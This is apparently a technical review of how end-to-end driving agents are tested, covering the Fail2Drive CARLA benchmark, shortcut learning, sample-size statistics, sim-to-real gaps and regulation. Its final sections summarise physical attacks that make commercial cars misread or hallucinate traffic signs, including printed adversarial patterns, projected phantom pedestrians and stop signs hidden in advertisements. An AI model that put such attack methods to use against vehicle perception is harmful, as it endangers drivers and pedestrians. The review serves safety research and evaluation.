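In the Wall class, a wall blocks the whole road. Four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road scene, and the fifth shows bricks. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes the wall after 60 seconds. This setup resembles a well-known test in which a real car drove at a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

All four agents' harmonic means fell from around 100 on the open road to 0.0 with the wall. TransFuser++ failed even though its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it, because the network had not learned to stop for the obstacle in its sensor data.

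The photograph clearly affected SimLingo in at least one case. Its planned path followed the pictured road, and it identified a vehicle in the picture. At another wall, SimLingo reacted, but it tried to change lanes and crashed.

But the photographs cannot explain all the failures. A score of zero implies that no run succeeded, including those with the brick wall. PlanT 2.0 also failed every time, and it does not use camera images. The agents probably failed largely because they lacked practice in stopping for a blocked road. To isolate the photograph's effect, a tester would need to put a plain wall and a photographic one at the same spot, and use an agent that stops for the plain wall.

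The FullyBlocked class, in which trucks, vans or hay bales close off the road, offers a partial comparison. TransFuser++'s performance fell by only 26.7 percent, so it often stopped for these obstacles, although it never stopped for a wall. PlanT 2.0's performance fell by 69.5 percent. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed into it.

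### Reliance on familiar cues

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the failures to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but was not the reason for it. In standard CARLA, every construction site has cones and a warning sign. A model that learns by copying an expert can therefore predict the lane change from the cones or the sign without learning that the blocked lane is the reason for it.

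To test this, the researchers removed parts of the construction site and left the lane blocked. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo, which depended less on the sign, fell from 75.7 to 56.1. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, even though it still received the exact position of the large warning sign.

The result for PlanT 2.0 is the clearest because the agent handled the complete site perfectly, whereas TransFuser++ failed most of the time even with the sign in place. The researchers suspect that TransFuser++ had memorized how the sign appears in lidar data, since SimLingo has no lidar and its performance dropped less without the sign. But the two agents differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

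Unfamiliar obstacles produced similar failures. When large objects that are not part of CARLA's usual scenarios stood in the lane, TransFuser++ scored 22.8 and the other three agents scored between 11 and 12. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own objects, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when it drove behind pedestrians walking in its lane, with collisions in 87 percent of cases. It often slowed down but described a car or cyclist that was not there. These false descriptions may have contributed to the crashes, because SimLingo's written reasoning can alter its driving. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without this reasoning. The text improved the outcome on 14.5 percent of routes and worsened it on 23.6 percent.

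The agents had not memorized everything. In the longitudinal category, where the car should brake for something that looks unfamiliar, the average fall was only 7.2 percent. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to a deer or a zebra than to a pig or a crocodile, and HiP-AD placed its detection box around the animal's legs. The detectors seem to have learned a general category of upright shapes with legs, which is broader than CARLA's pedestrian models but narrower than living things in general.

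Reliance on cues can also make an agent react when it should not. PlanT 2.0 swerved wide to avoid a single mailbox on the center line, apparently because small objects in that position resemble the cones of a construction site. SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes for a construction site that was not in its way, though it usually drove on. A stop sign on a billboard is also a familiar cue in the wrong place, so an agent could do well on crowds and harmless objects and still stop for the billboard.

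### How much six pairs can show

With 100 pairs and 17 classes, each class has about six pairs. ImageOnObject has three pictures, so each appears on perhaps two altered routes.

Even a perfect record on so few routes is weak evidence. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate *p* and *n* trials are independent. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

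*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100 this gives 0.0295, or about 3 percent. For large *n*, the result is close to 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that passed all six printed images could still stop for more than a third of such images in general. Repeating each route three times gives 18 runs but not 18 independent trials, because each route's picture, road and angle of approach stay the same. To learn about printed images in general, a tester needs more pictures and places; extra runs on the same six routes help much less.

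The pairs also allow a simple test of whether the object made any difference. If it had no effect, a pair whose two routes end differently would be equally likely to favor either route. The chance that five such pairs all point in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, and for six pairs it is 0.031. A class with six pairs can therefore meet the usual 0.05 significance threshold only if the outcome changes in the same direction in all six, and the class of five walls cannot meet it. The agents clearly failed at these five walls, but five examples are weak evidence of how they would handle other walls.

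The overall drop of 22.8 percent also depends on the mix of classes. The same agents would have shown a larger drop on a benchmark with more walls and fewer crowds, so the figure is not an estimate of how often they would fail in traffic.

None of the printed images shows a stop sign, so the benchmark does not test the case that Weedman filmed. That case should not be hard to add, because the Gerstenecker and colleagues project page offers a toolbox for building and sharing new scenarios. At each location, a researcher could compare the agent's response to an ordinary advertisement, the same advertisement with a stop sign in it, and a real stop sign. The real sign would check that the agent obeys stop signs at all.

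### Newer agents on the same routes

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, lists results for several agents not among the original seven. The last column is calculated from its figures.

| Agent | Success rate (%), familiar → altered | Harmonic mean, familiar → altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7 → 62.7 | 75.2 → 65.5 | 12.9% |
| BevAD | 83.3 → 68.7 | 85.3 → 74.9 | 12.2% |
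| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 → 52.7 | 71.9 → 57.4 | 20.2% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 → 70.7 | 91.7 → 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 → 75.0 | 93.3 → 78.3 | 16.1% |

The best of these agents drive much better than the original seven on both kinds of route, but the average gap between the two is 16.0 percent, almost the same as before. A high rank on familiar scenarios is also a poor predictor of performance on the altered ones. AlignDrive led the Bench2Drive table in June 2026, but it scored slightly below the older TransFuser++ on the altered routes.

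*AutoAgent0* adds a second system around an existing agent. A separate detector looks for obstacles, and fixed rules check each path the agent proposes. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model chooses another maneuver, such as braking, reversing or driving around the obstacle. With this system, BridgeDrive's success rate on the altered routes rose from 75.0 to 85.3 percent.

In one example, the system stopped in front of a wall showing an image of a road and drove on after the wall was gone. Its obstacle detector uses lidar and was trained on 2,520 labeled scenes made in CARLA. The sensor data is therefore sufficient to detect such a wall, at least after training for that purpose. The study did not measure how much of the overall improvement came from the detector. The system did not change SparseDriveV2's success rate in the robustness category.

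*AutoAgent0* also includes a driving test of AESOP, the two-stage monitor that Sinha and colleagues had flown on a drone but never used to control a car. An adapted version reduced SparseDriveV2's success rate from 75.0 to 52.5 percent on familiar routes and from 52.5 to 45.0 percent on altered ones, probably because it intervened too often and kept the car from making progress. The test covered 80 pairs with one run per route, and the original design might do better than the adaptation.

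*ROSE-Drive* reports the highest scores, with a success rate of 96.5 percent for BridgeDrive, averaged over both kinds of route. However, its developers used Fail2Drive routes to revise the system's driving skills and coordination rules. A version frozen before that revision raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67.2 to 80.0 percent, and the revised version raised it to 92.0. The 80.0 percent is the better measure of how the system handles scenarios its developers have not worked on. On routes kept out of the revision, the final system raised the driving score of another agent, AutoMoT, from 79.5 to 91.8, so the revisions did more than fit individual routes.

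Additional training can also help an agent even when it doesn't include the benchmark's scenarios. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive on CARLA's public training routes, had an expert planner take over around crashes and other mistakes, and trained the agent on the expert's corrections. Its success rate on the altered Fail2Drive routes rose from 55 to 66 percent, and it slowed and stopped at blocked roads where the original often hit the obstacle. They had also replaced the language model inside SimLingo, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain, although the two versions performed similarly in an early comparison.

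In the robustness category, the retrained agent scored 80.7, compared with 86.8 for the original. An agent that has learned to stop for more obstacles may also react to more things it should ignore. But the category has only about 30 pairs, so the drop could be due to chance. In repeated tests by Ling and colleagues, SimLingo's success rate varied by about 2 percentage points over Bench2Drive's 220 routes, and results on a smaller set would vary more.

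## How closely the simulator matches real images, sensors and traffic

The *Fail2Drive* results come entirely from CARLA, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a car behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on the road. It can come from the rendered images, the simulated sensors, the car's motion or the other road users. A simulator may also give different results when a researcher repeats the same test.

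### The same software in a room and in a simulator

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same driving agent on a physical vehicle and a simulated copy. This is expensive with full-size cars, so researchers often use model cars. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car fitted with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles. They recreated the car and the tracks in the game engine Unity, using photographs of the real floors as textures.

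They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular agent that found obstacles with the depth sensor. Besides fully simulated and fully real drives, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved through the room but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting an obstacle.

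| Agent and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
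| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The end-to-end network failed on the hard track only in simulation. Its failures in the unfamiliar room and the modular agent's failures on the hard track occurred only in the real world. The evidence is stronger for the failures that occurred only in simulation. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, but 0.08 for 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 and 0.10 for 0 of 3 against 3 of 3.

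To find out why the modular agent failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact obstacle positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The failures therefore came from the real depth sensor, whose errors the simulated sensor did not reproduce.

The end-to-end network probably failed on the simulated hard track because it had learned from real images and the rendered ones were unfamiliar. Most CARLA agents learn from CARLA's images instead, so a real street would be unfamiliar to them, and their scores in CARLA may be too favorable.

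### Images and light

Lambertenghi and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, to compare simulated and real images from matching positions. In scenes with obstacles, the simulated images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images 0.93. The mixed-reality score is high partly because most of the pixels in those images come from the real camera. The score for simulated images is also hard to interpret, because the index compares the same small area in both images and a slight shift lowers it even if the rendering looks realistic.

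Changing the images and observing the driving is more informative. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap!* with three steering networks on a 1:16-scale car and its simulated copy. They trained a separate version of each network for each environment. While the car drove, they altered its camera images with 19 kinds of disturbance, such as fog, blur or changed brightness, each at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs.

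The simulated and the physical car did equally badly in 58 percent of the pairs, while the physical car did worse in 27 percent and the simulated one in 15 percent. The total number of failed laps was similar, at 197 in simulation and 206 on the real track, although Stocco and colleagues conclude that failures are more frequent in the real world. Severity differed more clearly, with the car leaving the track for good in 152 simulated laps and 191 real ones.

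Changes in brightness, contrast and color saturation produced the largest gap between the simulated and physical cars. Under these changes, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the track, and the physical car only 7. Reduced image quality, such as heavy compression, produced a smaller gap in the physical car's favor, with 35 such laps to the simulated car's 30. The lighting result matters for billboards because drivers pass them in sun, shade and glare. A CARLA test under one clean lighting condition could easily miss a failure that occurs at dusk.

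Optimized noise did more harm in simulation than on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues added a fixed noise pattern to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a curve, to push the steering to one side. The simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 pairs of simulated and physical runs, and the physical car did worse in none. One network, Chauffeur, failed 8 of 12 simulated laps and no physical ones. They suggest that a simulator's clean, predictable pixels are easier to attack. But they added the pattern digitally, so the result does not account for any effect lost when a patch is printed and filmed from a distance. They also ran each configuration only once per environment, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

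CARLA's rendering can also cause errors in software trained on photographs. For example, the detector used by Elhafsi and colleagues misidentified a working CARLA stop sign as a picture on a billboard. Unrealistic rendering can also make a misleading object more effective. The patches that Wong and colleagues exempted from the scene's lighting kept their colors in conditions that would have faded or darkened printed ones.

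### Lidar and depth sensors

In the model-car study, the simulated depth sensor's distances were wrong by 0.10 meters on average and by about a meter at worst. Although the average error was small, the real sensor caused four failed runs that the simulated one did not. An average over many points is a poor measure of whether the agent will detect an obstacle just after a bend soon enough. The sensor also had a range of only 5 meters, so these figures are weak evidence about the lidar on a full-size car.

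For roadside signs, the strength of the returning laser light may matter as much as the distance. Real traffic signs have a reflective coating that sends light back toward its source, and an ordinary printed billboard does not. An agent with lidar could in principle use this difference to distinguish a sign from a picture of one. CARLA's standard lidar offers no such clue, because it calculates the intensity of a return from distance alone:

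*I* = *I*₀*e*^(−*ad*)

Here *d* is the distance to the surface, *a* sets how quickly the air weakens the beam, and *I*₀ is the starting intensity. A stop sign and a poster at the same distance therefore return the same intensity. A CARLA test may make agents with lidar look more vulnerable to pictured signs than they would be after training on real data.

### Steering and braking

Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical commands to the real car and its copy. In left turns, the copy's turning radius was 0.81 meters smaller than the real car's 1.79 meters. In right turns, it was only 0.16 meters smaller than the real car's 1.14 meters, perhaps because the model had been tuned on right turns. The copy's braking distance was 2 centimeters shorter than the real car's 18 centimeters. The acceleration figures are less useful because they show the copy traveling 30 percent further in three seconds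 at a 70 percent lower average speed, which cannot both be true of the same period.

A simulator can match a real car's steering without matching its path. In the study by Stocco and colleagues, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the track, but the distributions of the cars' positions in the lane were not. Comparing only the network's outputs would therefore have made the simulator look accurate. The physical car followed a less smooth path. Possible reasons include noisier images and the delay before its mechanical parts respond.

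The braking error on the model car was about 12 percent. If a full-size car with a stopping distance of 15 meters had the same relative error, it would stop 1.8 meters from the simulated position. That difference would hardly affect whether a billboard causes a phantom stop, but it could affect whether a car that detects a partly hidden stop sign late still stops before the line.

The same test can also give different results in different simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping model failed on a road in Donkey and BeamNG but passed on the same road in Udacity. At least one of the three results must be wrong for the real road, though matching results could also have been wrong.

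### Other road users

Neither model-car study included other moving vehicles, so they provide no measurement of how realistic simulated traffic is. The behavior of traffic largely determines how dangerous a phantom stop is. Suppose a car follows the ego vehicle at the same speed *v* and can brake equally hard. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of at least

*g* = *vt*

where *t* is the following driver's reaction time. At 10 meters per second, a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 15 meters. A simulated driver that reacts within one step of CARLA's clock, 0.05 seconds, needs half a meter. The same phantom stop could cause a crash on the road and no infraction in the simulator.

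Replaying recorded traffic would give the other cars human speeds and distances. Gerstenecker and colleagues mention a benchmark that does this, CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios. But if the recorded driver behind never encountered a car that stopped for a billboard, the recording won't show how that driver would react. A vehicle that repeats its recorded path would drive into the stationary ego vehicle, and the tester would count a crash that a human driver might have avoided. Measuring the danger of a phantom stop therefore requires simulated drivers that react, with reaction times checked against those of real people.

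### Variation between identical runs

Even two runs with the same random seed can differ. In Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, the researchers repeated CARLA scenarios with vehicles and pedestrians whose actions were fixed. They recorded every position **p**ᵢ(*t*) in each of *n* runs and measured how far the runs spread around their mean path **p̄**(*t*). In its usual form, this deviation is

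*σ*(*t*) = √((1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖**p**ᵢ(*t*) − **p̄**(*t*)‖²)

The deviation reached 59 centimeters, while Chance and colleagues considered one centimeter acceptable for testing in a town. CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at 75 percent of its capacity or less and the simulation ended at the first collision. Running many simulations on one computer to save time could therefore make the results less repeatable.

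Game engines such as the one behind CARLA repeatedly read the inputs, update the physics and draw the image. In many games, the length of the physics step depends on how long the last image took to draw, so a busy computer can calculate a slightly different motion. Processor cores may also finish their tasks in a different order each time. Rounding is less likely to cause differences between runs than people often assume, because the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors if it performs the operations in the same order.

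These tests had no driving agent, and an agent's reactions could amplify small differences between runs. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same input. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied flaky driving tests in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that one third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, with bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. The share of flaky tests depends on the simulator and on what counts as a failure. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1 to 5 percent for another set of driving tests.

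*Fail2Drive* runs each route three times, which can be too few to show that an agent's results vary. If an agent passes a route half the time, the chance that three independent runs all agree is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. If it passes nine times in ten, the chance is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent. For a paired comparison, testers can measure this noise by comparing two sets of runs on the route without the misleading object. The object's effect has to be clearly larger than the difference between those two sets.

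The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA. At that rate, running both routes in a pair ten times takes more than four hours, and doing this for 100 pairs takes 18 days on one computer. Short routes such as those in *Fail2Drive* reduce this time considerably.

### Simulators reconstructed from recorded streets

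Newer simulators such as NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM try to close the visual part of the gap by starting from real recordings. A car records a street with its cameras. A program then adjusts a three-dimensional model of the street until the model's view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. The program models moving vehicles separately, so a tester can place them on a collision course. During the test, it renders new images from wherever the agent steers the ego vehicle, which makes the test closed-loop.

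NeuroNCAP stores the street in a neural network that returns a color and a density for any point in space. HUGSIM stores it as a large number of small, partly transparent colored blobs, a technique known as Gaussian splatting. Both calculate the color of a pixel by adding up what lies along the line of sight:

*C* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*α*ᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *α*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the color of the *i*-th point or blob, counted from the camera, and *α*ᵢ is its opacity. The product is the share of light from that point or blob that passes through everything in front of it.

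The stored colors already include the sun and shadows at the time of recording. This makes the original street look real but complicates adding a new object. A billboard captured elsewhere keeps the lighting of that place and casts no shadow unless the program estimates the street's lighting separately. Correct lidar returns would require another model of how the surface reflects laser light. Changing the picture on a recorded billboard should be easier, because the panel's shape, position and shadow are already correct. Image quality also falls when the ego vehicle moves far from the recorded path, for example if it swerves away from the object.

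Gerstenecker and colleagues write that existing simulators of this kind lack a large variety of unusual scenes for closed-loop tests and do not isolate the cause of a failure. Testing an agent on the same reconstructed street with and without a stop sign on its billboard would address the problem of isolating the cause, provided that inserting the sign leaves no visible traces the agent could respond to.

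### Restyled images and learned world models

Generative restyling changes only the look of a simulator's images. To use NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, a researcher renders a scene in a simulator and exports guides, such as the distance of every pixel, the outlines of objects and a map of object types. The researcher also writes a text prompt describing the desired look, such as a wet street in the evening. Cosmos-Transfer then generates a video that follows the guides and the prompt.

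A researcher can easily add a new object by placing it in the simulator and letting the generative model paint plausible light and shadow around it, but the model may change the picture on the object. A map of object types labels the whole panel as a billboard and doesn't record what the panel shows. Outlines preserve a stop sign's octagon better than the letters inside it. The model could turn a pictured stop sign into a vague red shape or a real sign on a pole, so a tester has to check the images that the agent received. Restyling also leaves the simulator's lidar data unchanged, so the camera images and lidar data may no longer match.

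Stocco and colleagues measured the accuracy of an older restyling method, CycleGAN. It trains one network to make simulated images look real and another to do the reverse, and penalizes them when an image passed through both differs from the original. This requires no matching pairs of simulated and real images. The researchers restyled simulated images with known car positions and used them to train another network to estimate the car's position on the track. On 6,638 real images, its estimates were off by an average of 2.34 centimeters, or 4 percent of the road's width. The restyled images therefore preserved the shape of the road well, but this result does not establish that restyling preserves the picture on a billboard.

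A learned world model replaces the simulator. A network trained on driving videos takes the most recent images and the agent's steering and braking, and predicts the next images. The agent responds to those, and the cycle repeats. Wayve's GAIA-2, from 2025, generates driving video under such controls. Light and shadow usually look natural, but the model may have no separate record of a billboard, so the picture on it can change as the car approaches. Small errors can also accumulate because each new image builds on earlier generated ones. If the model outputs only video, the tester loses the privileged information that offers the easiest way to check whether a stop was required.

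Lambertenghi and colleagues write that neural rendering in general still produces artifacts and invented details, takes more computing time and does not fix errors in the vehicle's motion. Validating the simulator would also require more than a realistic appearance. Researchers would have to film a real misleading object from a moving car, recreate the same object and the same drive in the simulator, and compare the agent's responses at each distance.

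Mixed reality avoids most of these problems because the street, the camera and the car are real, but an inserted object still has to match the scene. In the model-car study, the software laid each rendered object over the camera image using a transparency mask. For the depth sensor, it kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each pixel. Neither step adjusts the object to the room's lighting. The researchers checked the object's position by dividing the area shared by the virtual and real objects' boxes by the total area the boxes cover. At 1.6 meters, this overlap was 0.68 for one obstacle in the center but 0.29 for two placed side by side. Errors toward the edge of the image matter particularly for billboards, which normally stand to one side.

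### What regulators require of simulation evidence

A manufacturer that uses simulation to get a vehicle approved has to show that the simulator is suitable. In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools, which covers five properties:

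- capability, or what the simulation can do and what risks its use carries
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces data from the real world
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, or what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, or how suitable it is for the driving system and conditions under assessment

A manufacturer cannot validate a simulator once and then use it for every kind of test. Tests that show realistic braking behind another car do not establish that the simulator renders a printed stop sign accurately. For a billboard test, the relevant evidence would be a comparison of the agent's responses to the rendered billboard and the physical one, at the same distances and in the same light.

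On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards, adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

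The rules take two legal forms. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, based on document WP.29/2026/137, under which authorities approve vehicles. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled ones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The second is a Global Technical Regulation, proposed in document WP.29/2026/139, which countries can build into their own systems. It requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety management system and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the testing methods, including simulation, must be credible. Simulation is therefore part of the evidence, alongside physical tests.

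Physical tests are expensive, so a tester has to choose which simulated results to check on a real car. Stocco and colleagues tried choosing by the steering network's uncertainty. They measured it by running each image through the network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and taking the variance of the steering outputs. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 configurations in which the simulated car had completed its lap without leaving the track. Repeating only the more uncertain half on the real track would have found 21 of those failures.

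## What tests on real vehicles have found

The software in commercial cars is closed, so outside researchers can rarely record the outputs of the detector or planner. They judge a test by the sign on the car's display or by the car's braking. Braking is a system-level effect. A false sign on the display is weaker evidence of such an effect, because some cars show signs to the driver without acting on them.

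### Altered signs and four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether printed patterns that hide a sign from research detectors also hide it from commercial cars. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They listed five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which four they had used, to protect the manufacturers.

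The researchers put up stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. The attack patterns came from RP2, SIB and FTE, which had caused no stop-sign violations in the main simulated drives of 2023. The researchers optimized each pattern on two public detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

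Each car passed each sign three times. Every car recognized the unaltered signs in all runs. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
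| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for patterns tested on detectors other than the one used to make them.

Three runs without a success are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because repeated runs of the same combination always had the same outcome. This argument has some merit, since if many patterns worked about half the time, some of the 30 combinations should have given mixed results.

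Their estimate of how widely the results apply is less convincing. They say the test represents at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Signs that a car remembers

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign, whereas the trackers in the simulated tests dropped a lost object after a few images. Wang and colleagues call the cars' behavior spatial memorization, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, rather than for a fixed time.

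Suppose an approach to a sign contains *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store what it detects, and an attack succeeds in each with probability *x*. If the periods are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a real sign: *x*ᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

An attack that hides a sign has to work in every period, while one that creates a false sign has to work only once. If each attack has a 50 percent chance of working in each of five periods (*x* = 0.5, *m* = 5), the overall chance of success is 3 percent for hiding a sign and 97 percent for creating one. The real difference is probably smaller because successive views of the same sign resemble each other.

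The researchers applied a version of these formulas to one published method, SIB, which includes both kinds of pattern. They filmed the printed patterns outdoors and ran six other detectors on the images. The calculated success rate was 12.4 percent for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 percent for creating a false one. They tested only the sign-hiding patterns on the cars, so the 64.2 percent figure is a prediction.

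Memory cannot fully explain why the patterns failed on real cars. C1 had no such memory, yet all six patterns failed on it, and both successes were on a car with memory. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the test cars had far more chances to detect the sign than they would have had on a road.

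Remembering detected signs is a disadvantage when a billboard shows a picture of a stop sign. If the car mistakes the picture for a real sign for one second, it may keep that sign in memory until it has passed the billboard.

### False signs on the display

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025) supports the prediction that false signs are easier to create. It tested generated pictures that detectors take for a road sign but most people do not. In a survey, 21 percent of participants thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary sign.

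The researchers drove two commercial cars from unnamed brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. They moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97 percent of passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. The researchers did not show the cars any other pictures for comparison, so it is unclear how much the special design of these pictures mattered.

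The same study tested a stop-sign picture in CARLA. The simulated car stopped for it in all ten runs but never stopped for pictures made with three older methods. The software recognized the new picture from further away, which left time to act. In the tests on real vehicles, the cars displayed a false speed limit, but whether they would brake for a false stop sign remains untested.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

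### "Phantom of the ADAS" in 2020

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments in which a misleading image made a commercial car brake. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system, and a phantom is a flat image that such a system treats as a real object. The researchers tested the Mobileye 630, a device that alerts the driver, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware.

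Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. The Tesla approached at 18 miles per hour and slowed to 14. In another experiment, they added a stop sign to nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement, half a second in total, and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. Autopilot detected the sign and stopped the car. They describe one successful approach and no run with the unaltered advertisement, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. A television in the middle of the road is also easier for a car to detect than a billboard at the roadside.

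The researchers also measured how briefly an image could appear and still have an effect. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, gives 0.42 seconds as the duration that reliably misled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. The researchers' project page gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla, which appears to be the Mobileye figure.

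The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected the projected pedestrian because it was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusted the camera whenever it detected an obstacle. A car that required confirmation from a second sensor would ignore projections, but it would also ignore a real pedestrian that the second sensor missed.

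Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that cars with lidar would not have been vulnerable, because lidar measures distance and does not respond to pictures. His argument works for a projected pedestrian, which has no depth, but is weaker for a stop sign pictured on a solid billboard. The researchers did not test any car with lidar.

Tesla raised a different objection, declining to comment on the findings because some of the tests used an experimental stop-sign feature that the researchers had switched on, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020). This objection does not apply to the pedestrian test. It also became much weaker within about a year, when owners could switch on a beta version of the feature and Weedman's car stopped for a printed sign. *bAdvertisement* (2022) extended the idea of a hidden phantom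 sign from screens to printed advertisements.

Tesla's software and sensors have both changed since then. Full Self-Driving (FSD) has used a neural network since 2024, and Tesla's cars now rely solely on cameras, according to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Without radar, the cars can no longer receive conflicting camera and radar readings. The 2020 results therefore don't show how a current Tesla would respond to either image.

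### The wall painted as a road

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer, published a video in which a Tesla drives into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The wall was the last of six tests. The Tesla passed three of them and an SUV with lidar passed all six, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025).

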